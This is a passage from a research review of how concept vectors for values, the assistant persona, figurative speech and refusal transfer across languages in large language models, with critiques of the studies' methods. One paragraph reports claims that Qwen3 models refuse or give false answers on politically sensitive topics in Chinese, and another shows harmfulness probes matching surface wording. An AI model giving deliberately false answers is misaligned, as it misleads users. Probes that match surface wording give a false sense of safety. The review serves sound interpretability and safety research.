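If English vectors are also less noisy, as Schut and colleagues' topic vectors may be, they could easily outperform local ones. Xu and colleagues did not split their vectors into parts like this, so the explanation is untested. If it is correct, removing what is specific to English from the English vector should make it more similar to the others without making it transfer worse.

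### The assistant persona in 31 languages

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) compared many more languages in a newer model, Qwen3-32B. It studied the persona of a helpful assistant rather than a value, but the methods and problems are similar.

The researchers asked the model 50 questions, such as how to maintain friendships, first with no special instructions and then with instructions to play one of 30 roles, including an alien, a soldier and a hacker. A language model judged whether each answer was fully in character. They then subtracted the average hidden state of the fully role-played answers from that of the ordinary answers. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis and computed it separately in each of 31 languages.

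Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with an average of 0.743. To measure the noise, they computed some axes twice. The two English runs had a similarity of 0.969 and the two Swahili runs 0.886. If the errors in separate runs are unrelated, noise should reduce the measured similarity between two languages by a factor equal to the square root of the product of these figures:

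√(0.969 × 0.886) ≈ 0.93

If English and Swahili had exactly the same axis, noise would lower the measured similarity to about 0.93. Correcting the measured 0.378 for noise raises it only to 0.41. This is good evidence of a real difference, and most comparisons of concept vectors lack such a check. But repeating a run doesn't expose errors that occur every time, such as mistranslations. A language model translated the roles and questions, and nobody checked the Swahili.

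The researchers grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, because Qwen's developers have not published the make-up of its training data.

| Share of Common Crawl | Languages | Similarity to English axis | Similarity with an alternative method | Answers fully in character (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1% | 11 | 0.846 | 0.918 | 82.4 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 0.777 | 0.860 | 68.4 |
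| Under 0.1% | 9 | 0.577 | 0.713 | 37.9 |

The alternative method contrasts the assistant with only five roles, chosen because they are especially unlike it. It gives higher similarities throughout but puts the languages in the same order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any particular figure.

The correlation between a language's web share and its similarity to English was 0.774. Yoo and colleagues tested several other explanations. The model stayed in character less often in low-resource languages, which left fewer answers to average, but using all the answers gave the same correlation. Similarity to English vocabulary did not explain the correlation either. The trend also appeared in Gemma 2 27B (0.834) and, more weakly, in Llama 3.3 70B (0.482).

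How finely the model splits a language into tokens is a stronger rival explanation. Its correlation with similarity to the English axis was −0.875, larger in size than web share's. When the researchers put both into one statistical model, both still mattered, about equally. Balani and Panda, with only nine languages, could not separate the two. In Qwen2.5, resource level had a correlation of 0.70 with the loss of accuracy on their harder test after they allowed for translation quality. The correlation fell to 0.28, no longer distinguishable from chance, once they also allowed for token splitting.

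The axis was also longer in languages with more web text, with a correlation of 0.904. A shorter axis means that the model's ordinary and role-playing states are closer together. Cosine similarity does not depend on length, so two languages could have a high cosine similarity even if the contrast is much weaker in one of them.

Chinese is an exception to this pattern. It has one of the largest web shares, but its similarity to English is only 0.621, the lowest of any high-resource language. Its average similarity to the other non-English languages is 0.509, while those languages average 0.785 with one another. Chinese also has the longest axis of any language, so a weak contrast is unlikely to explain its low similarity.

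Qwen3 comes from a Chinese company, and Yoo and colleagues suggest that its Chinese persona may include some rule-following that its English persona lacks. They cite reports that Qwen3 models refuse to answer or give false answers on politically sensitive topics in Chinese. They also used a relative of the logit lens to find the words most closely linked to each axis. "Recommendations" or "policies" ranked first in 26 of the 31 languages, while the words linked to the Chinese axis included "adherence". The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The result does resemble Xu and colleagues' finding that English, presumably the language Llama 2's developers cared about most, had the most distinctive vectors in that model.

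Steering with a language's own axis affected harmful answers slightly more than steering with the English one, so the differences in direction influence behaviour somewhat.

### A different direction or a bad estimate?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models*, found even lower similarities for low-resource languages. They trained classifiers on five Qwen and Gemma models in 16 languages to separate true from false statements about where cities are, and positive from negative opinions of hotels, and compared the classifiers' weights across languages. For the hotel opinions in Qwen-1.8B, German and French had similarities above 0.6 with English in most layers. Tamil, Telugu and Oriya typically stayed below 0.3, both with English and with one another.

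These low figures may not mean that the model represents truth or sentiment differently in Tamil. On the statements about cities, where the similarities followed the same pattern, the Qwen-1.8B classifiers were right only 40 per cent of the time in Tamil, 43 per cent in Telugu and 47 per cent in Oriya, while guessing would give about 50. A classifier that performs no better than chance has not found a direction for truth, so the angle between its weights and the English ones is almost no evidence about the concept. Li and colleagues treat the low accuracy and the low similarity as two separate signs of weak representations, but low accuracy could easily produce low similarity.

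*Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports a very different result for sentiment. In Gemma-3, Qwen-3 and Llama-3.2, the vectors for English, German, Chinese, Indonesian and Javanese all had similarities of at least 0.937 with a multilingual vector. Javanese, the low-resource language in the group, reached 0.970 in Llama-3.2. The models are newer, but high similarity is also easier to reach in this comparison. If the multilingual vector includes a language's own data, it will automatically be somewhat similar to that language's vector. For example, the average of five equal-length vectors at right angles to one another has a similarity of 0.45 with each of them. This effect is far too small to explain 0.97, but it makes that figure hard to compare with a direct similarity between English and Javanese.

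Testing a direction from one language on another can help to distinguish a real difference between the languages from a bad estimate. If a low-resource language has its own direction for harmfulness, a vector computed from that language should work better than a transferred one, given enough examples. Aziz and colleagues compared the two in six low-resource languages, using the same few labelled prompts either to compute a local direction or to adjust the threshold for the direction from high-resource languages. With few examples, the transferred direction usually worked better. The local one improved as the number of examples grew, as one would expect if noise had caused much of its poor performance.

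They also trained classifiers on high-resource data plus examples from one low-resource language, then tested them on that language and on other low-resource languages. The average F1 score was 0.912 on the language that supplied the examples and 0.908 on the others in Gemma-2-9B, 0.843 and 0.792 in Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.804 and 0.628 in Llama-3.1-8B. Low-resource languages seem to share most of the features the classifiers use in Gemma, but fewer of them in Llama. Since the harmless prompts were easy to classify, the shared features may be mostly surface features.

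Comparing vectors at the same layer could also miss a direction that languages share but represent at different layers. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* reports that refusal directions in one Qwen model line up across languages when they are taken from different layers.

### Does a dominant language pull the others closer or stand apart?

Xu and colleagues cautiously suggest that developers should avoid letting one language dominate the training data, partly because English differed from the other languages in Llama 2. But their evidence comes from three model families that differ in many other ways, including their tokenizers and their training after pretraining. Only experiments that change the language mix and nothing else can isolate its effect.

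*The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024) varied the balance between two copies of English that a model had to learn as separate languages. As one copy became more dominant in the training data, the model's representations of the two became more alike. Performance on the rarer copy also improved, well beyond that of a model trained on the same amount of the rarer copy alone. The Llama 2 result would suggest the opposite. The experiment is artificial, because the two languages have identical grammar and express the same ideas, but it shows that dominance alone need not make a model's representations of two languages less alike. Something else about Llama 2 may explain its result, such as chat training that used mostly English.

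Harrasse and colleagues varied the mix with real languages. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20 and 90 per cent of the data, and used a tokenizer trained equally on all five. They also trained a model with no English at all. To see how far the languages shared features, they counted how often each feature became active in each language and calculated the entropy of the result:

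H = −Σ p × log p

Here p is a language's share of the feature's activity. After scaling, H is 0 for a feature active in only one language and 1 for a feature equally active in all five. In the 12-layer models, H was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output, whatever the share of English in the training data, and even when there was no English. Models with four layers did not show this pattern, so it may require a certain depth.

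Despite these shared features, a vector for fairness might point in different directions in the five languages, because a concept vector can combine many features in different proportions. The experiment also didn't test languages as rare as some are in real training data. Even when 90 per cent of the data was English, each of the other languages made up 2.5 per cent, about 80 times Hungarian's share of Llama 2's training data.

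## Does a value direction found in one language change behaviour in another?

A value direction found in one language often changes behaviour in another, at least in languages that the model writes well. Researchers have used vectors found in English to shift a model's answers about its values in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, and vectors found in Chinese to do the same in five other languages. But the effect varies widely between models and languages, and related experiments suggest that it is less reliable in languages with little training data. Most of the evidence on values comes from questionnaires and two-option dilemmas, so we know less about the effect in ordinary conversation.

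### Adding a vector from another language

Written as a formula, steering is:

h′ = h + α × v

Here h is a token's hidden state at some layer, v is the concept vector, α is the strength, and h′ is the state passed to the next layer. In cross-lingual steering, v comes from texts in one language (the source), while the model reads and writes in another (the target).

Suppose the English vector for loyalty is (0.8, 0.6) and the Spanish one is (1, 0). Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.8. With α = 2, the Spanish vector moves a hidden state from (1, 3) to (3, 3), while the English vector moves it to (2.6, 4.2). The English vector moves the state 80 per cent as far in the Spanish loyalty direction, and also moves it 1.2 at right angles to that direction. Raising α to 2.5 for the English vector would make up the shortfall but increase the sideways movement to 1.5. Whether the sideways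 movement does any harm depends on how the later layers use it, which cosine similarity doesn't measure.

The same steering strength α can represent very different amounts of steering in different studies. Some researchers scale every vector to length 1, so a strength of 1 can change the hidden state very little. Others measure strength relative to the average length of a hidden state, so a strength of 1 adds a vector as long as the average hidden state. Researchers usually try several layers and strengths and keep a combination that shifts the output without spoiling the text. If they choose that combination in one language, steering may do worse in another simply because a different layer or strength works best there.

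To interpret the result, we need to know how the model behaves without steering, since a model that already favours a value can't shift much further towards it. We also need to know the effect of a random vector of the same length, because any large change to the activations can change what a model writes. It also helps to test a vector found in the target language. If that vector works much better than the foreign one, the effect transfers badly, but if both fail, the problem is probably in how the model handles the target language. In the experiments by Schut and colleagues, English topic vectors generally worked better than vectors from the target language, while in the persona study a language's own axis worked slightly better.

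### Twelve Chinese social values

In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu and colleagues used their dilemmas about patriotism, the rule of law and ten other Chinese values for steering as well as probing. The dataset has 14,400 items in each of six languages (Chinese, English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish), or 86,400 in total. In each language, they computed the vectors from 12,000 items and tested them on the other 2,400.

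For each value, they computed a difference-in-means vector from the two kinds of option and scaled it to length 1. They steered in the half of the layers where the two means were furthest apart. They tried strengths from 0 to 5 on Chinese text, where scores dropped sharply above 1, so they used 1 for every language. A gate adds the vector only when its cosine similarity with the hidden state is already above 0.1. This helps to avoid changing unrelated text, but it also skips hidden states that point away from the value, where steering might be most useful.

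Even without steering, the models' preferences varied by language. The researchers showed each model a dilemma with the option that upholds the value and asked it to rate, from 0 to 4, how much this option resembled its own choice. They appear to report the scores as percentages of the maximum. Mistral-7B averaged 63.6 in Chinese and 91.4 in Russian, and Llama-3.1-8B scored notably low in Arabic. The two Qwen models were more consistent across languages.

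In one dilemma, the governor of a mountainous county must decide whether to develop tourism at the expense of wildlife habitats. Developing tourism counts as upholding freedom, on the grounds that local governments should be free to choose their own path. On a scale from 0 to 4, Mistral rated this option 0 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian. The researchers chose this case because Mistral is especially sensitive to language. The dilemma is also an odd test of freedom.

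The table gives the average score before steering, with the gain from steering in brackets.

| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 (+5.6) | 93.7 (+3.2) | 90.2 (+6.0) | 89.6 (+6.7) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.0 (+2.4) | 89.0 (+1.8) | 91.8 (+0.3) | 87.3 (+0.4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.5 (+4.5) | 88.5 (+4.1) | 87.0 (+5.5) | 81.7 (+18.1) |
| Mistral-7B | 63.6 (+19.9) | 88.1 (+3.5) | 79.6 (+10.2) | 91.4 (+1.8) |

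The average gain over these sixteen cases is 5.87 points. Mistral in Chinese and Llama in Russian account for 40 per cent of the total gain, and without them the average is 4.0. Both started from unusually low scores, so they had more room to improve. Qwen2.5-32B gained only 1.26 points on average, but Qwen3-8B gained four times as much from similar starting scores, so lack of room doesn't explain the larger model's small gains. A vector of length 1 may be too small to have much effect on it.

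The figures need some caution. For Llama in Russian, the study reports that a rival method based on sparse autoencoders raised a starting score of 81.69 by 24.69 points, which is impossible if the scale ends at 100.

The caption of a second table, which covers only Qwen3-8B, describes its figures as the same agreement scores (Likert scores, in the study's terms), but the text describes them as support rates, meaning the probability that the model picks the value-aligned option over its rival. The text is almost certainly right, because the unsteered averages in this table are about 62, far below the agreement scores of around 90. Qwen3-8B strongly endorses an option when asked about it alone but picks it much less reliably when also shown the alternative, so the agreement scores may partly measure a general tendency to say yes.

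Steering raised Qwen3-8B's support rate by 5.57 points in Chinese to 9.29 in Japanese. The effect differed greatly between values. For the rule of law, it was 29.2 points in Japanese, 21.7 in Russian, 15.6 in Chinese and 8.5 in English. For freedom and for democracy, it was close to zero in Chinese but between 3.8 and 7.7 points in the other three languages. The rival method raised support for both of these values by 7 to 8 points in Chinese, so the model's Chinese answers on them can be changed.

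The values that were easiest to read from hidden states were not the easiest to steer. When the researchers used the vectors to classify unseen options, freedom was among the values with the highest accuracy and the rule of law among those with the lowest. Torop and colleagues also found cases in English where a vector worked well as a probe but poorly for steering.

The cross-lingual test applied vectors computed from Chinese dilemmas to five other languages. The test items were translated into French and Vietnamese for this experiment. Scores rose in all five languages, which suggests that the languages share at least part of what the vectors encode.

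However, the study has no control with a random direction, so some other vector of the same length might also have raised the scores. It does have a control for the choice of layers, on Qwen3-8B, and the results support the selection method. Steering in the selected layers raised the agreement score by 1.62 points, compared with 0.48 for randomly chosen layers. Steering in every layer lowered the score by 4.99 points and made the text much more repetitive.

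Steering had little effect on Qwen3-8B's scores on the knowledge test MMLU. They changed by −0.28 points in science and technology, −0.49 in the humanities and +0.04 in the remaining subjects. The rival method based on sparse autoencoders lowered scores by 5 to 7 points. The gate probably helps because it can switch steering off for questions unrelated to values.

An automatic scorer also rated answers steered with the vectors as less harmful in all four categories of FLAMES, a safety benchmark, on 371 open-ended Chinese questions. On ValuePrism, an English dataset about values, steering improved accuracy for five of seven values. So the effect isn't limited to the format of the original dilemmas, but these two tests cover only Chinese and English.

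### Ten values from English conversations

The Chinese study computed its vectors from texts that the model reads, whereas Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, computed theirs from the model's own answers. They took 26,334 opening messages from real conversations with chatbots and had the model answer them without special instructions. They also had it answer under instructions to prioritise one of the ten values in Schwartz's theory.

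GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. The difference in means between the two groups gives an "intrinsic" vector when computed from the uninstructed answers and a "prompted" vector when computed from the instructed ones.

They then tested the English vectors on translations of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which Schwartz developed for people. In the standard version, the model rates its resemblance to a described person on a six-point scale. In a second version, it answers in free text, and GPT-4o rates the answer from 0 to 10. The table shows the average gain across the ten values for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

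| Vector and format | English | Chinese | Spanish | French | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic, six-point scale | +1.86 | +1.37 | +2.13 | +2.05 | +1.29 |
| Prompted, six-point scale | +2.44 | +1.49 | +2.71 | +2.46 | +1.95 |
| Intrinsic, free answers | +1.03 | +0.85 | +1.01 | +1.06 | +0.93 |
| Prompted, free answers | +1.12 | +0.80 | +1.23 | +1.27 | +0.78 |

The English vectors worked about as well in Spanish and French as in English. They had less effect in Chinese and Korean, but the difference was small when the model answered freely and the vector was intrinsic. Han and colleagues also tested the vectors on translated dilemmas that set two values against each other and reported only moderate losses compared with English.

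These gains may be slightly inflated because the researchers chose the layer that gave the highest scores on the questionnaire itself, then used the highest strength that lowered the model's MMLU score by fewer than 5 points. All the vectors come from English, so the table doesn't show whether a Korean vector would have done better in Korean.

Some of the prompted vectors' transfer between languages may come from greater compliance with instructions, or from making the value's name more likely in many languages, rather than from the value itself. When the researchers removed each prompted vector's component along the intrinsic vector, the remainder still raised the Korean questionnaire scores by 1.96 points, as much as the whole prompted vector did. They link this remainder to following instructions in general. When decoded into words, it also favours standard terms for the value, including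 terms in other languages.

The intrinsic vectors are better evidence that a value's meaning transfers between languages. They raised the Korean scores by 1.29 points, but after the researchers removed the part shared with the prompted vectors, they lowered the scores by 0.58 points. In Korean, the increase seems to come from the shared part.

### One vector from five languages

Researchers can compute a vector from several languages at once instead of transferring it from one language to another. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) does this for 1,036 pairs of opposites, many of them related to values, such as loyalty and betrayal. Two language models wrote more than 2 million short stories in English, Mandarin, Russian, Spanish and German. Each story about one side of a pair is matched with a story about the other side that has the same setup.

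Vectors built without one language still detected concepts very well in stories in that language, with a median AUC between 0.997 and 0.999 in all three models. The stories all come from the same two generators, which makes the test easier than one on natural text.

Steering in several languages worked poorly. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B three everyday questions, such as what its favourite season was, in the five languages used for the stories and in Korean and Arabic. They steered the model with 20 of the vectors, and a language model rated how strongly each answer expressed the vector's concept, from 0 to 2. At the lowest steering strength, the average score was 0.28 for English, German and Spanish, 0.30 for Mandarin, and 0.24 for Russian, Korean and Arabic.

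Higher strengths produced repetition and a mixture of languages. For Russian, Korean and Arabic prompts, up to 75 per cent of the generated tokens were in a different script from the prompt. Use of the first person was the only concept that still received any credit, because the model kept repeating "I".

This is weak evidence against cross-lingual steering, because English did no better than the other languages. The steering was probably too strong. Scherbakov and colleagues got good results in their main steering tests with strengths from 0.1 to 0.5 relative to the typical length of a hidden state. The multilingual test used a reference length 10 to 16 times larger, so even its weakest setting was at least twice as strong as the strongest setting in the main tests. The published scores also have no unsteered baseline, so we can't tell whether steering caused any of the few answers that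 expressed the concept.

### Figures of speech, with all three comparisons

Figurative language should be harder to transfer between languages than values, because idioms and sarcasm depend on the conventions of a particular language. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm in six languages and four models. The researchers computed each steering vector by contrasting figurative texts with plain image captions in the same language. The models then continued other plain captions, and a language model judged whether each continuation contained the intended figure of speech.

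Steering with a vector from another language raised the average share of continuations containing the target figure of speech from 12.1 to 20.4 per cent across 408 combinations of model, source language, target language and figure of speech. After correction for multiple testing, 233 combinations showed a statistically significant increase and 6 showed a significant decrease. The share rose by 17.2 percentage points for metaphor but only 1.0 for sarcasm.

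The study includes the comparisons that most work on values lacks. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B as percentages of continuations, averaged over the figures of speech available in each language.

| Target language | No steering | Random direction | Own vector | Foreign vectors, one at a time | Average of the foreign vectors | Own vector without the shared part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
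| English | 10.2 | 13.8 | 21.9 | 26.0 | 29.8 | 8.6 |
| Chinese | 14.7 | 15.0 | 28.0 | 24.1 | 28.7 | 24.2 |
| Bengali | 1.1 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Spanish | 5.4 | 4.8 | 12.9 | 19.4 | 23.7 | 3.5 |
| Italian | 7.6 | 8.2 | 23.2 | 16.4 | 16.7 | 19.5 |
| German | 7.8 | 7.6 | 20.2 | 27.2 | 27.7 | 11.4 |

A random direction mostly had little effect, but in English it raised the share by 3.6 points. Without this control, researchers could easily mistake such a rise for a small effect of the concept.

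In English, Spanish and German, vectors from other languages worked better than the language's own. Liu and colleagues estimated the shared part by averaging the other languages' vectors for the same figure of speech, then removed that direction from the local vector. In English and Spanish, the remainder did no better than no steering. In Chinese and Italian, it kept most of the local vector's effect, so much of that effect is specific to the language. The researchers rescaled the remainder to the same length as the other vectors, which may exaggerate its importance.

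The shared part may not be specific to the figure of speech, because image captions also differ from figurative texts in genre and tone, and those differences could be similar in every language. In another test in English and Chinese, vectors for other figures of speech also raised the share of the intended one. Studies of values could use the same check, for example by testing whether a vector for patriotism raises support for equality.

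A failure to steer doesn't always mean that the vector is bad, as results for Bengali show. With Qwen3-8B, Bengali vectors raised the share of figurative text in other languages by an average of 18.9 points, but vectors from other languages had no positive effect on Bengali text. The model had learned a usable direction from Bengali examples but rarely wrote figurative Bengali, succeeding only 20.8 per cent of the time even when the prompt explicitly asked for a figure of speech.

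Ministral-3-8B reached 61.1 per cent with the same kind of prompt, and vectors from other languages raised its share in Bengali by 4.4 to 8.7 percentage points. The automatic judge was less accurate in Bengali than in the other languages, which may partly explain the low rates.

A similar limit may apply to values. If a model writes poorly in some language, a vector for fairness may have little visible effect in that language even if it correctly represents fairness. This matters more for free text than for a questionnaire, where the model only has to choose a rating.

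### Strengthening refusal

Refusing harmful requests is a behaviour rather than a value, but it is where a failure of transfer affects safety most directly. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) studied seven value concepts and found that directions found in English influenced how models respond to harmful requests in other languages. Wang and colleagues (2025) likewise found English refusal directions effective across the languages they tested.

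Most of those languages have plenty of training data. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in three low-resource languages, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. In one experiment, Ivanova added the English refusal vector to the model's hidden states to strengthen refusal, then measured the share of harmful requests the model still complied with.

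| Language | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Bashkir | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| Tajik | 0.92 | 0.43 |

The English vector almost eliminated compliance with harmful requests in Belarusian. In Bashkir and Tajik it cut compliance by about half, a larger absolute drop than in Belarusian, but compliance started so high that the model still complied with more than two in five requests. A developer could not rely on the English vector alone in those languages.

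The geometry fits this pattern. At the layer where Ivanova computed the English refusal direction, the Belarusian direction was closely aligned with it, while the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to it (cosine similarity of about −0.01). She also measured how well the hidden states of harmful and harmless requests separate, using the silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate groups and about 0 for overlapping ones. The score was 0.356 in English, 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir.

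The choice of layer may explain part of the shortfall. The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at around layers 20 to 25, rather than at layer 30.

The results cover only harmful requests. A vector that made the model refuse everything would score just as well, so a developer would also need to check how often the steered model refuses harmless requests in each language. The findings come from a single model. Ivanova, who is not a native speaker of the three languages, used her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi to check the machine translations. She has the least confidence in the Bashkir translations, so some of the Bashkir result could come from the model misunderstanding the requests.

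## Do the probes and vectors detect values or something that accompanies them?

A vector that ranks texts correctly in both Spanish and Korean captures some difference between the two sides of the pairs. That difference may be fairness or harmfulness, or something that accompanies them, such as topic, tone or translation style. The evidence, mostly from English, suggests that harmfulness vectors depend heavily on wording and that moral vectors partly reflect a general sense of good and bad.

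### What separates the two sides of a pair

Xu and colleagues define utilitarianism as maximising everyone's well-being, but their pairs come from a part of ETHICS that only labels which of two events is more pleasant. In the more pleasant version of one pair, the narrator and a brother get free milkshakes. In the other version, the narrator buys a giant cream cheese shake. The first version is also shorter, describes a gift instead of a purchase, and involves two people instead of one. A vector computed from this pair alone would contain all of these differences as well as the difference in pleasantness.

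Averaging over more than 18,000 training pairs should remove most accidental differences, but it can't separate utilitarianism from pleasantness. An egoist and a utilitarian would rank the milkshake pair the same way. Distinguishing the two views would require pairs in which the narrator gains but other people lose more.

In each fairness pair, one sentence repeats a stereotype and the other goes against it. One pair describes a mother either doing yardwork or cooking in the kitchen. Suppose hidden states had two numbers, the first for going against a stereotype and the second for being outdoors. The mother in the yard is at (1, 1) and the mother in the kitchen is at (0, 0), so the vector, their difference, is (1, 1). If the sentences described a father instead, the yard sentence would fit the stereotype, at (0, 1), and the kitchen sentence would go against it, at (1, 0). Both sentences score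 1 on this vector, so it can't show which one goes against the stereotype. *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (2023) criticises StereoSet for lacking this kind of comparison between groups.

Whether a sentence is set outdoors should average out over thousands of pairs, but how surprising it is may not, because a sentence that goes against a stereotype usually describes something less expected. Researchers could check for this by using the vector to score sentences that involve no social group, such as one about a kettle in the kitchen and one about a kettle in the garden. If the garden sentence scored as fairer, the vector would be tracking surprise.

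Some StereoSet items are also poor examples of stereotypes. *StereoSet* (2020) kept items only if at least three of five people agreed on how to classify them. But when *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), which introduced a rival dataset, had annotators judge 100 items from each, the majority accepted 62 of StereoSet's and 80 of its own. If that sample is representative, a vector that ranked every valid pair correctly and guessed on the rest would score about 81 per cent. The largest Llama 2 scored 82.6 in English, so the dataset may be limiting the best fairness scores.

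The problem is most serious for harmfulness. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports on classifiers trained on hidden states to separate harmful requests, including those in AdvBench, from ordinary instructions. These classifiers were almost perfect on new requests from the same datasets. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well, with accuracy usually above 95 per cent.

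GPT-4o rewrote harmful requests to make them harmless while keeping their structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifier for Gemma-3-4B still labelled about three-quarters of the rewritten AdvBench requests as harmful. When GPT-4o reworded these harmless requests, the classifier labelled 83 per cent of them as harmless. The classifiers also flagged 40 to 80 per cent of safe questions that contained alarming words, such as "how to kill a Python process".

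Wang and colleagues go too far in concluding that shallow pattern-matching is inherent in probing, because shallow patterns were mostly enough to fit their training data. Balani and Panda's English probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in French, even when the harmless ones sounded harmful.

Wang and colleagues also argue that the models themselves understand harmfulness, because they classified at least 96.5 per cent of harmful requests correctly when asked directly. But a classifier that only counts words can also succeed at this easy comparison, so asking the models about the cleaned requests would be a better test.

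Cross-lingual results have the same weakness. Translation preserves the topic of a request and much of its phrasing, so a vector that detected only talk of weapons and hacking could look similar in many languages and transfer well between them.

### Moral value or goodness in general

Even well-matched pairs may yield a vector for a broader distinction between good and bad. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tested this with 227 pairs of short English phrases. In some pairs, the phrases differ morally, such as comforting versus mocking a crying child. In others, they differ in prudence, manners, taste or reasoning, such as inspecting versus forgetting a tent before a camping trip. The rest involve no judgement of anyone's conduct. Five people who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs.

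In each of 14 models, the researchers had already selected ten attention heads that affected answers to moral prompts much more than answers to neutral ones. They measured these heads' share of the total effect of all heads on the new pairs. With the word "morally" in the prompt, the share for moral pairs was the same as for the other judgements of conduct (a ratio of 1.00). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90. So the models seem to use much the same heads to judge a cruel act and a careless one.

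Removing the same heads also cut the difference between the models' verdicts on acceptable and unacceptable scenarios from ETHICS by 37 to 39 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for ten random heads. The test used 400 scenarios from ETHICS, which is also the source of three of the concepts that Xu and colleagues studied.

In Llama-3.2-1B, 91 sparse autoencoder features that had seemed to detect morality depended on the cue word. Their average activation on neutral prompts rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when the researchers changed the last word to "morally". On moral prompts, the average fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when they replaced "morally" with "typically".

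Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, found that models confuse morality even with kinds of value unrelated to conduct. They wrote sentences in which morality and grammar varied independently, and people's ratings of the two were almost uncorrelated. Qwen2.5 7B's grammar ratings correlated at 0.74 with people's grammar ratings, but also at 0.43 with their moral ratings. The model gave a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop −3.77 for grammar, on a scale from −10 to 10.

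The difference-in-means vectors for morality and grammar also overlapped. When the researchers reversed the moral component of the hidden states, the grammar ratings became more accurate, which is causal evidence that the overlap affects the model's answers. The closed models they tested did not mix up grammar and morality, but some rated objects as less valuable when the sentence described something immoral.

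These results strengthen the suspicion that Xu and colleagues' vectors for different values overlap because they all encode a general sense of good and bad. Reblitz-Richardson's non-moral comparison directions can't settle this, because most of them represent concepts, such as tense and topic, that have little to do with good and bad. A better comparison would add vectors for prudence and etiquette in each language. Researchers could then remove what all the vectors share and check whether the moral vectors still match across languages.

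### What translation adds and leaves out

Xu and colleagues give two reasons to think that relying on Google Translate did little harm to their results. First, noise that affects all languages similarly should leave the overall patterns intact. Second, translated text often keeps traces of the original, which should make the vectors for other languages more like the English ones, yet the English vectors in Llama 2 still differed from the rest.

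The first argument is weakest for low-resource languages, where machine translation tends to be worse. Bad translations could lower accuracy and similarity in Chichewa much more than in French. But they can't fully explain the differences between languages, because Llama 2 and BLOOMZ did badly in different ones. The second argument concerns only the angles between vectors, so it doesn't show whether the translated texts express what speakers of the language would call fairness.

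StereoSet's annotators all lived in the United States, as *On The Role of Reasoning in the Identification of Subtle Stereotypes* (2023) notes. A Tamil translation therefore tests whether a model recognises stereotypes familiar to Americans when they appear in Tamil. Translation also carries over the dataset's flaws. *BanStereoSet* (2024), a Bangla version, had to correct 58 sentences that used unrelated groups or attributes and 47 with irrelevant or harmless stereotypes.

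Xu and colleagues acknowledge that cultures interpret values differently and suggest that an English vector's errors in another language might reveal such differences. But bad translations and noisy vectors can cause the same errors.

A good translation can preserve much of a text's moral content. In *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, Skórski (2026) used Claude Sonnet to translate into Polish about 50,000 English social media posts that annotators had labelled by moral foundation. Classifiers predicted these labels almost as well from the Polish versions as from the originals, with AUC typically differing by 0.01 to 0.02. Slang, vulgarity and cultural references caused the most trouble.

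This supports using a strong translator for a language with plenty of text, but is only weak evidence about Google Translate in Chichewa. The labels also come from readers of the English posts, so the test can't show whether Polish readers would see the same moral content.

Poor translation doesn't seem to explain all the differences between languages in models' moral judgements. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) translated moral texts between English and Chinese in both directions. The dataset whose translations scored higher on an automatic measure of closeness to the original meaning produced the larger effects on judgements. If poor translation caused the effects, we would expect the opposite.

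*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared 13 models' answers with human judgements from English sources, Chinese sources and people answering in each of six languages. The models generally did best in English, even when the human judgements came from Chinese sources or from people answering in their own language, so English-origin labels can't fully explain the advantage of English. These results concern the models' answers, not their concept vectors.

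None of the studies of value vectors described so far used pairs that native speakers had written separately in each language. The dilemmas about twelve Chinese social values were written in Chinese and then translated into the other languages. Researchers could ask Korean speakers to write their own pairs about loyalty, then compare a vector from those pairs with one from translated pairs. If both vectors ranked unseen native pairs equally well, translation would be much less of a concern.

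### What a control task can rule out

A probe can also succeed by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their probes identified parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "walk" might always count as an adverb. The labels follow no linguistic rule, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. They define selectivity as:

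selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The second probe's score on the real task is therefore much weaker evidence about what the hidden states contain, although it is just as high.

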